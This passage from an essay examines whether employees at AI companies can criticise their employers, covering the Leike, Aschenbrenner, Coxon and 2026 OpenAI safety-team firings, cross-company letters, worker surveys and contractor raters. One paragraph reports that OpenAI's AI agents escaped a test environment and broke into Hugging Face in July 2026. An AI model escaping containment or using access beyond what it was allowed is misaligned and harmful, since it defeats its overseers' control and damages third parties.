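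Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had much more to do. The company still broke up Leike's team and moved its work into other groups. It then created a safety committee that included Altman, who left it in September. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. So his public criticism helped to change who oversaw safety, but he made it only after his private criticism had failed.

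Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at OpenAI, Meta and, in a slightly different form, Google after Gebru's departure. A company hires idealistic people to study the harm its products could do and for a while gives their work priority. As commercial pressure grows, executives lose interest and the team loses resources. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. In this pattern, people can speak freely inside their team, but the team's conclusions stop affecting decisions.

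OpenAI fired another member of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 and gave a leak as the reason. Aschenbrenner said that the leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. He also said that he had written a memo about what he saw as weak security and had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises his account and warns that it is only one side of the story. OpenAI later said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns hadn't led to his dismissal.

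### OpenAI's open critics in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI researchers were criticising their employer in public without resigning first. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, wrote on X that he thought AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. A day later his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that OpenAI allowed him to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

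OpenAI also changed some of its policies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits.

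Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company based its policies on how quickly its own technology was advancing. Public opinion may also have mattered, because a series of safety incidents had turned voters and politicians against the industry. People close to several AI companies told Curi that executives now expected some regulation and wanted to shape it. The researchers probably had some influence, but several other forces were pushing in the same direction.

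The worst of the incidents had happened in July, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI behaviour, and another research organisation examine its internal records. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

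A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Each also described on X what the company had told them (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026; Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026; ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
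|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR; he got no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; keeping models' behaviour open to monitoring | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details first |
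| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked |

They also denied telling the news site The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's newest model. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

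OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluator, but it hasn't published its evidence. A research leader wrote to staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter, and that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it would keep bringing in outside evaluators.

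Wang's answer explains why she still had access to the inbox, but it doesn't address whether she read messages after she no longer needed to. OpenAI hasn't said which document went to whom. Its rules for what Korbak could tell METR would settle much of the argument about him, since the company had invited METR in, but outsiders haven't seen those rules.

Colleagues can't infer much from the fact that three critics lost their jobs, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff dismisses 25 people a year for mishandling information, and 100 of the staff are outspoken critics. If critics break the rules no more than anyone else, about 0.5 of them would be dismissed in an average year, and three or more in only 1.4% of years, so three dismissals would look very suspicious. But critics who work with outside auditors handle and share more documents. If that makes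 them five times as likely to break a rule, three or more would be dismissed in about 46% of years. The calculation assumes the dismissals are independent, which the real ones probably weren't, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures.

Information rules have come up in four disputes: the four dismissals at Google in 2019, Mitchell's in 2021, Aschenbrenner's in 2024, and the three at OpenAI in 2026. An engineer needs only the code to dispute a colleague's work on it, but someone who thinks the whole company is taking too much risk may need documents from other teams and may want an outsider to check her reasoning. She is more likely to break a rule about information, and a company that wants to get rid of her is more likely to find that she has. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 probably wouldn't cover what she tells a non-profit evaluator like METR, because it isn't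 among the recipients listed in the Act.

An independent panel could hear such a case confidentially and then tell staff whether the company had good grounds, without publishing the documents. So far, OpenAI's employees have had to choose between believing a company statement that gave no details and believing three former colleagues who have a stake in the answer. Korbak's post from September shows that people had felt free to criticise OpenAI. The three wrote that current staff were now "afraid to speak", which is plausible, but no survey from before and after the dismissals has tested it.

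### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that could improve itself.

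*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon's argument in more detail. Coxon thought the companies' safety work couldn't withstand commercial pressure, though he didn't call it fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

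He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left after four months and would have received his first shares after six. He therefore had no financial reason to talk up Anthropic's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about the effects of a race. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. This is milder than his first post, because he was objecting to the company's strategy and its likely results, not to a particular decision he had watched it make.

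Several colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and set out a plan to keep building, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), on a software developer's blog.

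Few chief executives have responded to a resignation like this one by agreeing with it, but agreement wasn't the change Coxon wanted. Amodei published an essay about slowing the pace of development, and in November an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. Altman announced on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, following Anthropic's example. Coxon's posts, which had over 115 million views within a day, probably added to the pressure for these steps, although the Hugging Face break-in had already created a good deal of it. Both companies continued to train more capable models.

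### Agreement or a narrow range of opinion

Anthropic's staff look unusually united. Either they really do agree, or people with other opinions leave, never join or keep quiet.

Much of the agreement is probably real. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has told applicants ever since that AI could be catastrophic, so people who believe this have a reason to apply. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Hubinger's post is also hard to explain as conformity, because he said publicly that his employer had no solution to the problem he works on.

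The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described in *The People Make the Place* (1987) how a company can become uniform without anyone suppressing dissent. People apply to organisations that suit them, managers hire people who fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Even if every step is friendly and voluntary, the company ends up with fewer people who can notice a mistake the others all share. Coinbase looked more united after 5% of its staff took its offer to leave because people who didn't fit had gone.

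Coxon's case is therefore a weaker test of tolerance than it seems. His colleagues endorsed a warning that Anthropic's leaders had been giving for years. They disagreed about what followed from it, and Coxon left because he thought the warning meant he should. An employee would take a greater social risk by arguing that the danger is exaggerated, that Anthropic's support for regulation is self-serving, or that the company should publish its models' weights. Reports of the September dispute quote no current employee taking a position like these. Perhaps nobody there holds such views strongly, or perhaps those who do keep quiet because the opposite views are popular.

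An earlier resignation suggests some strain beneath the agreement. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in his farewell letter that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no examples, so his complaint is hard to assess.

Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers also complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company and the Pentagon clashed early in 2026. In that case, too, researchers held Anthropic to limits it had already announced. The company could learn more about the range of opinion by surveying all staff anonymously each year, asking how far they agree with a few of its main strategic claims and how willing they would be to give their view in a meeting. If 30% doubted a claim but only 5% would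 say so in a meeting, staff would be less united than they appear.

### Letters across companies

Employees of rival AI companies have begun to sign statements together. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

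OpenAI supported the petition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a company statement saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to that work. So the signatories were asking for something that employers were willing to endorse, and the petition did not commit any of them to slowing down.

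Many people nevertheless signed anonymously. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), a programmer who copied the list on the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though senior executives had signed the statement. People withhold their names for many reasons, such as avoiding online abuse, but some may have doubted that the executives' approval would last. Six of the 13 people who signed the more confrontational "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 did so anonymously.

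Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, staff at Google and OpenAI signed another letter, which urged their own companies to keep limits on military uses of AI. The signatories thought that officials were playing the companies off against one another, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The case for polling people before a meeting is similar. A letter can show staff that they aren't alone, but it doesn't oblige executives to act, and OpenAI and Google both went on to sign agreements with the Pentagon.

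In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted the companies to keep the models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

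OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Altman had also praised a proposal from his chief scientist for limits on AI development across the industry.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these fears, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the report describes active debates inside both companies, so these employees weren't silent at work. They complained that the people in charge didn't take the danger seriously enough. In the terms used for Irish hospital doctors, this is closer to feeling that speaking up changes nothing than to fearing punishment.

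### Surveys of AI workers

A survey published in October 2026 by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, seemed to contradict the picture of outspoken researchers. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

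Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports these percentages without giving the sample size or explaining how the agency found its respondents. If 100 people answered, chance alone could move the 82% by about seven or eight points either way. If the agency recruited them through a post about AI safety, the figure could be far too high even with a large sample. "AI workers" might also include anyone who builds AI features for an online shop, so the survey may be weak evidence about frontier labs. The agency is also a marketing firm, which gains publicity from a striking number.

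The question would produce a high figure almost anywhere, because it asked whether people had ever kept quiet about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews in ordinary industries, 85% of interviewees had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a superior. Even if the 82% is accurate, it gives no reason to think AI workers are more silent than consultants or advertising staff.

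Better surveys of technology workers exist, but none covers the frontier labs. Doteveryone, a British think tank, surveyed about 1,000 UK technology workers in 2019. Of these, 28% had seen decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society, and 18% of those had left their company as a result. Among AI workers, 59% had seen such decisions. The survey at least has a known sample size and covers decisions that respondents had witnessed, although it predates today's AI companies.

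David Widder and colleagues (2023) addressed more directly whether freedom to argue about code extends to challenging the company. For *It's about power*, they surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the engineer's industry should exist. Engineers could often get a bug fixed, but even fairly senior ones tended to lack the power to resolve larger concerns, and worries about money or immigration status limited what they would risk. The sample wasn't random, so the results don't show how common these experiences are.

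A useful survey of frontier labs would cover the past six months instead of employees' whole careers, separate concerns about the work from concerns about the company's direction, and include contractors. An outside body would have to run it, since staff who doubt their employer may not trust its own survey.

### Who can afford to speak

Widder and colleagues' title points to another explanation for the openness at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is that their researchers are hard to replace. Curi reports that top AI researchers are so scarce that competition for them has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. On this view, executives tolerate criticism and pay so well because they need to keep these researchers, and team-building would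 not produce the same tolerance in a company whose staff were easy to replace.

The strongest example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. The staff won because they could all leave at once and take the company's value with them. But the letter also tested whether employees could dissent from their colleagues, since anyone who supported the board was in a very small and visible minority, as Aschenbrenner was.

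Employees who would take longer to find another job risk more by criticising the company. Suppose that every critic has a 5% chance of dismissal. A researcher with several rival offers might lose one month's pay before starting again, an expected loss of 0.4% of a year's income. A less sought-after employee who needs six months to find work has an expected loss of 2.5%, and probably has smaller savings to live on. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa may also have to leave the country if she is dismissed, since she usually has 60 days to find another employer who will sponsor her.

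Scarcity is only a partial explanation. Gebru was among the best-known researchers in her field, and Korbak and Balesni had skills that several labs wanted, yet all three lost their jobs. The Maven letter succeeded with support from thousands of ordinary engineers as well as a few specialists. Scarcity seems to make executives listen to researchers as a group and to make dismissal less harmful to an individual, but it doesn't reliably prevent dismissal. Its effect may also be temporary, because if AI systems take over more of the research, companies will need fewer of the researchers they now fear losing.

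Coxon's case shows how hard it is to separate money from culture. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, but two leading labs had hired him as a researcher and he had OpenAI shares to fall back on. A recent graduate on the same team could have held the same opinion and heard the same assurances that dissent was welcome, while having much more to lose.

The people with the least bargaining power often work for contractors. AI companies pay these firms to supply "raters", who check and score a model's answers and see its mistakes all day. Ed Stackhouse rated answers for Google's chatbot through the contractor RaterLabs. In May 2023 he wrote to members of the US Congress, warning that the pace required of raters could make the chatbot dangerous. The next month RaterLabs dismissed him and five colleagues who had campaigned for better working conditions. The Washington Post reported that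 the company cited business conditions. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board.

In 2025, according to WIRED, another contractor, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. The layoffs came during a dispute over pay and conditions, and some of the workers believed the company was punishing them for complaining. Google said the contractors were responsible for their own workers' employment. That may be legally correct, but a rater who reports a dangerous answer can have a safe and friendly team, and a client famous for promoting psychological safety, while her job depends on a third company that can lose the contract. SB 53 doesn't protect her either, since it covers only employees.
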